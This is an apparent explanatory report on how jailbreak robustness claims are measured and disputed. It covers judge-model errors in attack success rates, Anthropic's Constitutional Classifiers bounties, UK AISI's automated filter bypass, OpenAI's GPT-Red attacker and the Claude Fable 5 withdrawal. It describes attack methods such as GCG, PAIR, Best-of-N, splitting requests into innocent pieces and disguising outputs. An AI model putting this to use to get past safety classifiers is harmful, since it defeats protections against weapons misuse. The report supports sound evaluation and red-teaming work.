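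The likely cause was the scoring instructions, which described evasive answers as ones that retreat into fiction or general education. Many attacks ask for harmful content in exactly those forms, and the small judges seem to have scored the responses by their form. Human raters put compliance at 27% to 28% on a small sample of the responses, well above even the reference judge's figure, though they used slightly different categories. A tester who relied on one of these small judges could wrongly report that a defence had held. Bin Safi recommends printing how many responses the judge put in each category, which takes no extra effort and would have shown that one category was missing.

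### "A Coin Flip for Safety"

A judge that agrees with people on ordinary responses may do worse on the strange text that attacks produce. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested this with four open models, 100 requests from HarmBench and five kinds of attack:

- sending the plain request repeatedly;
- GCG, which searches for a string of text to add to the request;
- a version of GCG that uses a judge's scores to guide the search;
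- PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewording the request;
- Best-of-N, which makes random changes to the letters and tries up to 10,000 times.

StrongREJECT's judge screened all the outputs, and people then rated 6,642 of those it had flagged as harmful. They used a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), counting 3 or higher as harmful. They rated attempted compliance, so instructions that would not work could still count. The researchers rechecked 90 pieces of the hired raters' work and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

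People found 1,437 of the flagged responses harmful and 5,205 harmless. (The paper swaps the percentages, giving 78% as harmful, but it also reports that ratings became less common from 1 to 5, which fits the counts.) The judge was therefore wrong about nearly four in five of the responses it flagged, even though content did not have to be useful to count as harmful.

The researchers next gave four other judges 2,746 of these responses, half harmful and half harmless. Their average accuracy was only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. The HarmBench classifier, for example, was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. On some requests, the judges were nearly unanimous but usually wrong.

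The title somewhat overstates this result. One judge had already flagged every response in the sample as a successful attack, so the sample left out the plain refusals that almost any judge classifies correctly. A judge with 55% accuracy on this sample could still be right about the great majority of all outputs. But the flagged responses determine the ASR, so errors on them matter most.

To see how the errors affect published comparisons, the researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people confirmed. In the case the paper highlights, Best-of-N fell from the highest ASR to the lowest.

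This correction is reasonable for a tester who stops at the first flagged response, but it can understate the success of an attack that produces many. If a request has ten flagged responses and each has an independent 20% chance of being a real success, the chance that at least one is real is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses per request for this reason. Multiplying by precision also leaves out successes the judge missed, so it can only lower the ASR. The reversal is good evidence that the original ranking was unreliable, but it is weaker evidence that Best-of-N is a poor attack.

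Judge error also adds up over repeated attempts, as in the re-test of circuit breakers. Feng and colleagues used 1,000 attempts per request. With that many attempts, a judge that wrongly marks 0.1% of failed attempts as successes would report at least one success on 63% of requests, even if the attack never worked.

### Other sources of noise

Two careful teams can get different results even with a perfect judge. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) trace these differences to several stages of a test.

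Test sets are often small. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 42% to 58%. A developer who reports a 45% success rate and an outsider who reports 55% might be measuring the same attack on the same system.

Software details also affect the attack success rate (ASR). Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable choices of conversation template, text filter and numerical precision. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85%, and without a system message it was 47%. An outsider who accidentally changes one of these settings may seem to contradict the developer's figure.

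Many tests also use greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most probable next word, but most products add some randomness. A model that looks safe under greedy decoding can still give harmful answers to a noticeable share of real users. The difference can also mislead attackers, because a prompt that works under greedy decoding may not work reliably in the product.

Scoring also adds noise. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on about 5.3 million responses and found that attack success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% for particular models. They also cite evidence that judges wrongly flag more responses from models with circuit breakers than from comparable models. This could make circuit breakers look weaker than they are, but it probably doesn't explain the multi-turn breaks that Li and colleagues reported, because people checked those.

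Beyer and colleagues concede that a small test is enough when the effect is large. Nasr and colleagues raised the attack success rate against several defences from near zero to near 100% and checked their successes by hand, so noise of this size cannot explain those results. It could explain many of the smaller differences between attacks or defences in the literature.

### Correcting a reported rate

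Suppose an outsider scores 1,000 responses, one for each request, and the judge counts 200 successes, an ASR of 20%. The correction needs two error rates. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that the judge counts as successes, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of real successes that it misses. As in the earlier formula for judge accuracy, a true success rate of α produces an average reported rate of α(1 − FNR) + (1 − α)FPR. Solving for α gives

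α = (reported rate − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this formula, which dates from 1978 and which researchers have long used for imperfect medical tests. The error rates have to come from responses that both people and the judge have scored. The first judge below has the error rates that the *AI Security Leaderboard* measured for its own judge on 600 responses, and the second judge is invented.

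| Judge | FPR | FNR | Reported ASR | Corrected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Security Leaderboard* | 2.3% | 23.6% | 20% | 23.9% |
| Invented lenient judge | 15% | 10% | 20% | 6.7% |

With the first judge, the corrected ASR is (0.20 − 0.023) / (1 − 0.023 − 0.236) = 0.177 / 0.741 = 0.239, which is higher than the reported 0.20 because this judge misses many real successes. With the lenient judge, only about 60 of the 200 counted successes are real, and the true rate is a third of the reported one.

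Lee and colleagues show that a judge's raw verdicts overstate low success rates and understate high ones. The two errors cancel when the true rate is FPR / (FPR + FNR), which is about 9% for the first judge and 60% for the lenient one. The corrected rate is also uncertain. If the lenient judge's error rates came from 100 failures and 100 successes labelled by people, their method gives a 95% confidence interval from zero to about 15%.

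The formula becomes unreliable when the judge is little better than chance. On a sample that is half harmful, the denominator, 1 − FPR − FNR, equals twice the judge's accuracy minus one. At 54% accuracy the denominator is 0.08, which multiplies any error in the numerator by 12.5. The corrected rate can be negative if the reported rate is below the estimated FPR. The data are then compatible with an attack that never works, but they do not prove that it never works.

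Applying a judge's error rates from one model to another is also risky, because one model's responses may be harder to score. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) demonstrated this with judges marking two models' answers to exam questions. In biology, one judge's value of 1 − FPR − FNR was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. Using shared error rates for both models in that subject could lead to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. The same could happen when comparing a defended model with an undefended one, since a defence may change how responses read.

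The leaderboard's false positive rate (2.3%) and false negative rate (23.6%) depend partly on how the testers sampled responses. They chose 400 of the 600 responses so that the judge had flagged half of them. In an ordinary run with few flagged responses, the false positive rate would probably be lower and the false negative rate higher. The judge also missed 33% of real successes in biology but only 11.4% in cyber security, so a single correction would not suit both.

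Finally, the formula needs error rates measured on the same unit that the ASR counts. If the ASR counts a request as broken when any of 50 responses succeeds, the formula needs the FPR for a whole request, not for a single response. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% FPR per response could wrongly count 39.5% of requests as broken under this rule, so subtracting 1% would leave nearly all of that error in place.

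### One success or a rate

One real exception is enough to refute a worst-case claim, such as "no customer can get the assistant to reveal the murderer", so the tester does not need a representative sample. The tester does not need the judge's error rates either, because a person can read the output. The attack only has to fall within the threat model and succeed against the version of the system that the claim describes.

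Ten verified jailbreaks don't refute a claim that attacks succeed on at most 5% of requests unless the tester also reports how many requests they tried. Even when the total is known, chance can make a true claim look false. If the true rate is exactly 5%, a test of 100 requests will produce nine or more successes about 6% of the time. Judge error can distort the result more than chance. With the lenient judge above, a system with a true ASR of 5% would appear to have an ASR of about 19%.

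The requests have to be comparable too. An outsider who tests only the topics a model handles worst may find serious weaknesses, but the result cannot replace an average over all topics.

### Checks before changing a claim

Disputes over reported breaks, such as the one over a jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, are easier to settle if someone has already reviewed the outputs by hand, run a baseline, reproduced the attack and tested whether the answers are useful.

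For a worst-case claim, a reviewer only has to confirm one success. For a rate, Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 outputs by hand whenever an attack or defence is new. The sample should include responses that the judge did not flag, since reading only the flagged ones cannot reveal missed successes. In Bin Safi's study, pairs of human raters agreed on only 85% of responses from one model and 79% from another, so it helps to have two people rate some of the same responses and to publish how often they disagree.

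A baseline shows how much of the result comes from the attack. Nguyen and colleagues recommend sending the plain requests to the same system, with the same settings and as many attempts as the attack had. In their tests, the older open model Vicuna gave harmful answers to 24% of plain requests with one attempt each, according to a judge that followed StrongREJECT's instructions. PAIR, which could draw on up to nine responses per request, reached 34%, so it may have added little beyond the extra attempts. Running the attack on the same model without the defence shows how much the defence helps. If the attack works equally well on both, the defence probably adds little protection against it. If it works much less well on the defended model, the defence may still be worth keeping even though the published claim about it was too strong.

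Someone else should then reproduce the attack on the same version of the model, with the settings that users get. Most models answer with some randomness, so the share of repeat attempts that succeed is more informative than whether every attempt does. A failed reproduction is ambiguous if the developer has changed the system in the meantime, so testers should record the version and keep the full outputs.

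The last check is whether the answer is useful to the attacker. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measures this with questions that have known answers, including school maths problems. The researchers make a model refuse the questions, jailbreak it, and compare the accuracy of its answers with that of the original model. The "tax" is the fraction of the original accuracy that is lost. If the original model gets 80% right and the jailbroken one 60%, the tax is 25%.

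Usefulness is harder to judge for dangerous instructions, because testers cannot safely try them out. The leaderboard's human raters were not subject experts, so for technical requests they asked whether an answer was specific and consistent enough for an expert to assess. An answer that met this standard shows a serious failure to refuse, but not that the instructions would work. Testers rarely need to ask whether other kinds of harmful output would work, because a threatening letter, for example, can do damage as soon as the model has written it.

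## How have AI companies changed their claims after outside tests?

AI companies have seldom withdrawn a robustness figure after outsiders broke the system. More often they have repaired or replaced the system and made a new claim about the new version. Anthropic's record is the best documented because it has published results for several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters meant to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In early 2025, Anthropic's main evidence for a version practical enough to use was the percentage of attacks it blocked. By 2026, the main evidence was the number of hours attackers had spent without finding a universal jailbreak.

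### Filters trained from written rules

The "constitution" in the name is a list of rules in ordinary language. Some rules describe permitted content, such as school chemistry, and others describe forbidden content, such as how to obtain restricted chemicals. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, turned these rules into filters as follows:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for every category in the rules.
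2. Software translates and rewords these examples, and recasts some in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A language model invents further attacks from descriptions of existing ones.
4. The team adds a large stock of harmless text and trains an input classifier and an output classifier on the whole collection.

After each token that Claude writes, the output classifier estimates whether the full answer will be harmful and stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. If a new danger appears, the team can quickly edit the rules and generate new training data instead of collecting examples by hand.

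Sharma and colleagues concentrated on universal jailbreaks because someone without expertise would need reliable help with many steps to make a weapon. They gave the example of an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of ten detailed answers in a row is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. But a method that works on one question is more likely to work on a similar one, so the real chance is probably higher.

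### Two results from early 2025

For the first test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. Anthropic offered a prize of up to $15,000 for finding one method that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports that participants submitted contained answers to all ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the attackers spent 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), which is why they report "over 3,000" hours.

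One report did seem to succeed, but the researchers did not count it because they traced it to a fault that released up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Excluding it makes sense in a study of classifiers, although an attacker would still get the text. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (May 2025), Anthropic later accepted that jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures are legitimate vulnerabilities.

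The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so it was far too strict to use. For the second test, the team built cheaper classifiers that covered only chemical weapons and ran about 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts against them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's post announcing the work, reports that the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That increase amounts to about 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations and could be due to chance.

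People had therefore spent thousands of hours attacking a system that was too strict to release, while the practical system had been tested only on a fixed set of generated prompts. Some of those prompts were designed to get past classifiers, but none were revised based on how these particular classifiers responded.

The percentage also depended heavily on the choice of attacks. With only its ordinary safety training, Claude failed on 86% of the generated prompts but about 14% of sampled prompts from the bounty. The two tests used different questions, grading rules and versions of Claude, so the attacks may not explain the whole gap. Still, readers would get very different ideas of how much protection Claude needed depending on which baseline they saw.

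The programmer Simon Willison objected to the bounty's goal, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps, but the headline claim counted only jailbreaks that worked on all ten.

### The public challenge

On 3 February 2025 Anthropic invited anyone to attack a guarded version of Claude for a week, using eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least the first question spent about 3,700 hours between them. Nobody got Claude to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak. It considered another's a borderline case because that attacker had to supply parts of the final answer. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

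Three days after the challenge ended, Anthropic added these results to the post that had announced the classifiers, with a dated change log. It left the earlier figures unchanged, which seems right because the challenge refuted neither of them. The bounty result described a different system, and the 4.4% described a fixed set of prompts. The challenge also didn't refute Anthropic's general claim, since the company had warned in the original post that the classifiers might not stop every universal jailbreak. It did show that readers should not have taken the failure to find a universal jailbreak to mean that none existed.

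Anthropic points out two ways in which the challenge was easier than a real attack. Participants could see from an automatic grader when an answer was good enough, while a criminal would have to try out the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it would normally try to block a successful method.

Anthropic's January 2026 post, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, summarizes these results less clearly. It says that the first generation cut the ASR from 86% to 4.4% and that a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak. The percentages came from the automated test, and the jailbreak was found in the public challenge; the invited bounty had found none. Someone reading only the later post could easily assume that all these figures described a single system.

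### From a percentage to hours of effort

In the May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic had to argue that its protections met its own standard for models that might significantly help people make such weapons. It cited the public challenge as evidence that the classifiers were hard to break. The four people who answered all eight questions had each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average.

Effort is a more useful measure here than a percentage, because an attacker can reuse a universal jailbreak once someone has found it. The main questions are how long the search takes and how long the method keeps working. But the 50-hour average leaves out everyone who failed. Dividing the 3,700 hours by the four successes gives 925 hours each, and participants found only one clearly universal jailbreak in all that time. The higher figures better estimate the time a crowd would need, while 33 hours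 is closer to what a talented individual might need.

Anthropic also made a new kind of claim in that report. It expected that effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would generally be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. The claim covers both the classifiers and how quickly the company repairs them. If each repair took five days, the limit would allow seven to 15 public jailbreaks a year.

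The evidence on repairs was encouraging but limited. Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from the earlier bounty into an older and a newer half. It trained a classifier on variations of the older attacks, and the ASR on the newer ones fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took less than an hour, though deploying it could take days. However, the people who wrote the newer attacks had never tried them against the retrained classifier, so this too was a static test. The retraining also raised the false alarm rate on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

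Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers in the public challenge were bigger than those it planned to deploy and had a higher target for false alarms. The deployed version might therefore be easier to break than the 33 hours suggested.

### The 2026 version

Further testing exposed two weaknesses in the older design. Attackers could split a forbidden request into pieces that looked innocent, or get Claude to disguise its answer so that a classifier reading only the answer would not recognise it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that such attacks also made Claude less capable. Its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. They saw this difference as a warning that someone might find a third attack that reduces accuracy less.

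Anthropic's solution was a classifier that reads both sides of the conversation together. To save money, a much simpler detector called a probe first checks the numbers Claude already computes while answering. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. Anthropic estimates that this adds roughly 1% to computing costs.

Cunningham and colleagues ran bounties on four systems, each with eight target questions. They called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

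| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals of ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier reading both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version without the probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final version with the probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The final version has the lowest rate, about one vulnerability per 198,000 queries, but a single discovery is weak evidence. If the final version were as easy to break as the older design, it would still have had at most one of their combined 14 vulnerabilities about 15% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems together, which had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. That is less than half the older design's rate, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 4% of the time. Changes in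 the questions and prizes between rounds might explain part of the gap.

Anthropic's post says that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% figure is the increase in refusals measured in the small 2025 sample, with classifiers for chemical weapons only. Compared with the older design in the table, the refusal rate fell from 0.073% to 0.050%, or about a third, and both intermediate versions had lower rates than the final one. The evidence for the reduction in computation is much stronger.

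Anthropic's main security claim for the final version is that people attacked it for an estimated 1,736 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. If every hour were equally likely to produce one, this result would rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about one per 580 hours. By the same calculation, the 3,000 hours of attacks on the 2025 prototype ruled out rates above one per 1,000 hours. The final version is far more practical than the prototype, but Anthropic has less evidence that nobody can find a universal jailbreak for it.

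The two-stage version's bounty also produced no attack that got answers to all eight questions. But Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and considerable effort. The claim for the final version rests on the same kind of bounty, which is a more direct reason for caution.

The claim also rests on a strict definition of a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues describe one as an attack that works consistently on a majority of questions in a domain, but they counted an attack as universal only if it got answers to all eight questions. The one high-risk vulnerability in the final version got answers to at least six, so it would arguably be universal under the looser definition. Anthropic drew the same distinction in June 2026, when it described a disputed jailbreak of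 Claude Fable 5 as "narrow, non-universal" (Willison, 2026).

### What UK government testers found

The UK AI Security Institute attacks commercial models with the developers' cooperation. By December 2025 it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. It also reported that some safeguards had improved greatly. Its experts needed ten minutes to get answers about biological misuse from one leading system, but more than seven hours from another released six months later.

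Those hours apply only to biology, which is heavily protected. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute's team, put the time needed for a jailbreak at about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The institute found almost no relation between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack, and concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into it.

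UK AISI's next result raised a problem for any claim stated in human hours, because the attack was automated. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026, reports universal jailbreaks for both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the input filter for OpenAI's GPT-5. The attacker could see only whether the system had blocked each query. Against Anthropic's classifiers, the attack took about 660,000 queries and cost $330. With some additional prompting, answers to unseen questions on biological misuse scored 68% on average for technical detail. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met its bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak.

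The automated attack used more than three times as many queries as the 198,000 that human attackers sent during the entire bounty for Anthropic's final 2026 version. A system that withstands months of human attacks can still fail against a program that sends many more queries.

However, the $330 figure is misleading on its own. UK AISI spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. The institute also used accounts exempt from bans. An ordinary user who triggered the filters so often would probably lose access, so the attack would be harder under realistic conditions, though someone with many accounts might manage it. The institute did not specify which generation of Anthropic's classifiers it attacked, so its result cannot be compared directly with the 1,736-hour claim.

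### OpenAI's internal attacker

OpenAI has tried to automate the search for weaknesses before release. Its July 2026 post *GPT-Red* describes a language model trained only to attack other models, mainly by prompt injection. GPT-Red earned a reward whenever an attack worked, while the defending models earned rewards for resisting and finishing their original tasks. On scenarios from an earlier public competition, it successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human attackers. It also got an AI agent running a real vending machine to sell expensive items for 50 cents.

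OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's attacks of the type OpenAI calls "direct prompt injections". On OpenAI's hardest benchmark for such attacks, it failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. OpenAI reports no loss of general ability and no rise in unnecessary refusals.

OpenAI's 0.05% attack success rate is the kind of percentage that Anthropic relied on less in its later claims, and it has similar weaknesses. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 in settings held out of training, but the attacker was GPT-Red, whose attacks the model had already learned to resist. GPT-Red had also finished training before GPT-5.6 was ready. A better test would let GPT-Red keep training against GPT-5.6, or use an attacker from another organisation. The figure is also a rate per attempt. If attempts were independent,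 an attacker who made 1,000 of them would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

In its system card for GPT-5.6, the document that describes the model's testing at release, OpenAI reports spending over 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. According to the security site Penligent, the card also discloses that outside testers at UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber attacks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours.

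Another outside test produced a more favourable result for the same model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, put the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but at more than $14,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. FAR.AI's software mostly recombined known techniques, whereas UK AISI's experts could invent new ones and learn from each failure. OpenAI had also blocked the institute's specific attacks before launch. The two results are therefore compatible, and the $14,000 is best read as the cost for attackers with little skill of their own.

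### An old jailbreak for a new DeepSeek model

The Chinese company DeepSeek did not repair a known weakness in its models. In January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on its R1 model, and all 50 worked (Fortune, 2025). More than a year later, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI in *Security Stress Test*. The model refused every harmful request they made directly, so a test that used only direct requests would have given it a perfect score.

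They then tried a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked on every request without changes and took about 15 minutes of effort. Two other attacks, which took 45 and 150 minutes to prepare, each succeeded 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, unlike Claude under the attacks that Cunningham and colleagues studied.

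Struppek and colleagues stress that DeepSeek cannot repair copies of the model that people have already downloaded. But they ran their attacks through DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could have added a filter for a jailbreak that was already public. The open weights therefore don't explain why the old attack still worked there.

### What the companies published afterwards

| Outside finding | Response | Source for the response |
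|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreak in the public challenge, February 2025 | Results added to the original post | Anthropic |
| Automated jailbreaks of Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters, February 2026 | Both companies developed specific countermeasures before publication | UK AISI |
| Universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, 2026 | Several updates to the safeguards | The Decoder |
| Universal cyber jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 before launch, 2026 | Attacks blocked, findings included in the system card | Penligent |
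| Old jailbreak of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, May 2026 | No response reported | Struppek and colleagues |

Only the first response put the outside result in the same place as the original claim, where later readers would see it. DeepSeek may have had nothing to correct, since Struppek and colleagues cite no robustness claim by the company.

Patches were the most common response, but they are hard for outsiders to evaluate. UK AISI's experts developed the GPT-5.5 jailbreak in six hours, and it worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then made updates, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. On 24 April, OpenAI (2026) added information on safeguards to the GPT-5.5 system card, but the dated note describes the addition as covering API access, not as a correction.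 UK AISI doubts that better classifiers alone will stop its automated attack and recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many queries.

Including outside findings in the launch document, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6, avoids the need for a later correction. However, the outside testers attacked versions from before the final fixes, so buyers learn how earlier versions failed but not how long the released one would resist attacks by the same experts.

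## What happened when the claim for Claude Fable 5 was disputed?

Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after launching it. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round the model's cyber security filters, and the US government had responded with export controls. Anthropic's central claim was that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, and Amazon's finding did not contradict it. The two sides disagreed about how much a narrower bypass mattered. Few outsiders have seen Amazon's report, so the public evidence only partly settles who was right.

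### The claim and the tests behind it

Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. When it launched Fable 5 on 9 June, Anthropic said that new safeguard classifiers had made the model "safe for general use". When these detect a request about cyber security, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

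The launch post's robustness claim was more cautious than the word "safe" suggests. An outside bug bounty had "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". Specialist testers had also found none for long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, though UK AISI had made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic added that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible. It aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale.

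Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes the tests in more detail:

| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two that each worked on one task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| UK AISI | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then some multi-step malicious tasks |
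| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier method | Exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's launch safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks | No compliance with single harmful requests |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of tasks, against 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |

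Participants in the public bounty spent the 1,000 hours attacking a different model. That model's safeguards used the same classifier as Fable 5 but a different probe, which Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation in the system card. Participants also could not automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block. Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours rules out only rates above about one per 330 hours, by the calculation applied earlier to Anthropic's 1,736 hours.

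The private bounty did target Fable 5, but its 2,000 submissions were too few to add much evidence. Attackers in the public bounty succeeded about twice in 100,000 attempts. Even if Fable 5 had been ten times easier to break, there would still have been about a two-thirds chance that every private submission failed.

None of the 30 public jailbreaks that the unnamed partner tried on Fable 5 worked, but UK AISI's experts needed only a few hours to develop one that worked on single questions. Adaptive attacks like theirs usually do better than static tests. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it expected the classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". UK AISI's results roughly fit that prediction for long tasks, on which its attack was still unreliable after about two days, but not for single questions. The institute warned against using these times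 to compare Fable 5 with other models, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test.

Anthropic had disclosed partial bypasses on the day it launched Claude Fable 5. Anyone who read the system card closely would have expected more bypasses to follow.

### Pliny's jailbreak

Shortly after the launch, a pseudonymous researcher known as Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny described using several AI agents to craft the prompts. The evidence was screenshots of answers about cyber attacks, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what Pliny said was the model's system prompt.

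Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. It said Pliny had only coaxed the model past its own refusals, which is possible with nearly every language model, and had not defeated the separate classifiers. According to Anthropic, some of the answers had not come from Fable 5, and the others contained general information that was already public. Anthropic also said it had reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had got genuinely dangerous content past the safeguards. It later added that it does not try to stop people extracting the system prompt, which it publishes itself.

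The dispute was partly about what counts as a "jailbreak". Anthropic counted only attacks that get past its core safeguards and give real help with serious harm. Many researchers would also count an attack that overcomes a model's refusals, and Anthropic itself lists refusal training among Fable 5's defences. Pliny may well have defeated that defence. But the launch claim was about universal jailbreaks of the cyber safeguards, so doing so would not refute it.

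Anthropic's point about answers from other models is plausible, because a screenshot of a Fable 5 session can show an answer from Opus 4.8 if a classifier has fired. But outsiders could not properly check either account, since Pliny offered screenshots and Anthropic only summarized its review. Some observers still treated the matter as settled. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reports that the restriction on cyber attacks "was bypassed within days".

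The bug bounty company 0DIN ran its catalogue of known jailbreaks against each new Claude model. It reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) that 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, although the model's withdrawal cut the Fable 5 test short. That is a large improvement against old attacks. Hall does not give the size of the catalogue or say what the 11 jailbreaks obtained, so they may have had nothing to do with cyber attacks.

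The other test, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), tried automated attacks using 7,826 harmful requests of ten kinds. Both models resisted most attacks. Simple disguises almost never worked, and most of the successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies. The study counted an attack as successful when at least two of three judge models agreed that it was. A later version, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), required at least four of five judges to agree, which should reduce the number of attacks wrongly counted as successes. Neither version directly tests the launch claim, which concerned universal jailbreaks.

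### How Amazon's finding led to the withdrawal

Detailed news reports trace the withdrawal of Fable 5 to Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, though Hall blames Pliny's post. Amazon's researchers found their bypass while testing the new model and promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. At least five other companies contacted officials about the model that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

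On 12 June the government demanded that Anthropic fix the bypass or withdraw the model. That evening the Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national, even one inside the United States, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without the department's approval. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Accounts of that Friday differ. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and did not explain the threat. An official said the administration had already spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the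 model. Another source familiar with the government's thinking accused the company of a "lack of seriousness".

These accounts may be partly compatible. Officials could have spent the morning pressing for a voluntary withdrawal and then set a deadline, and Anthropic could have known about the bypass without knowing why the government considered it a threat to national security. It is unclear whether Anthropic refused to fix the bypass or only refused to take the model down while it disputed the finding.

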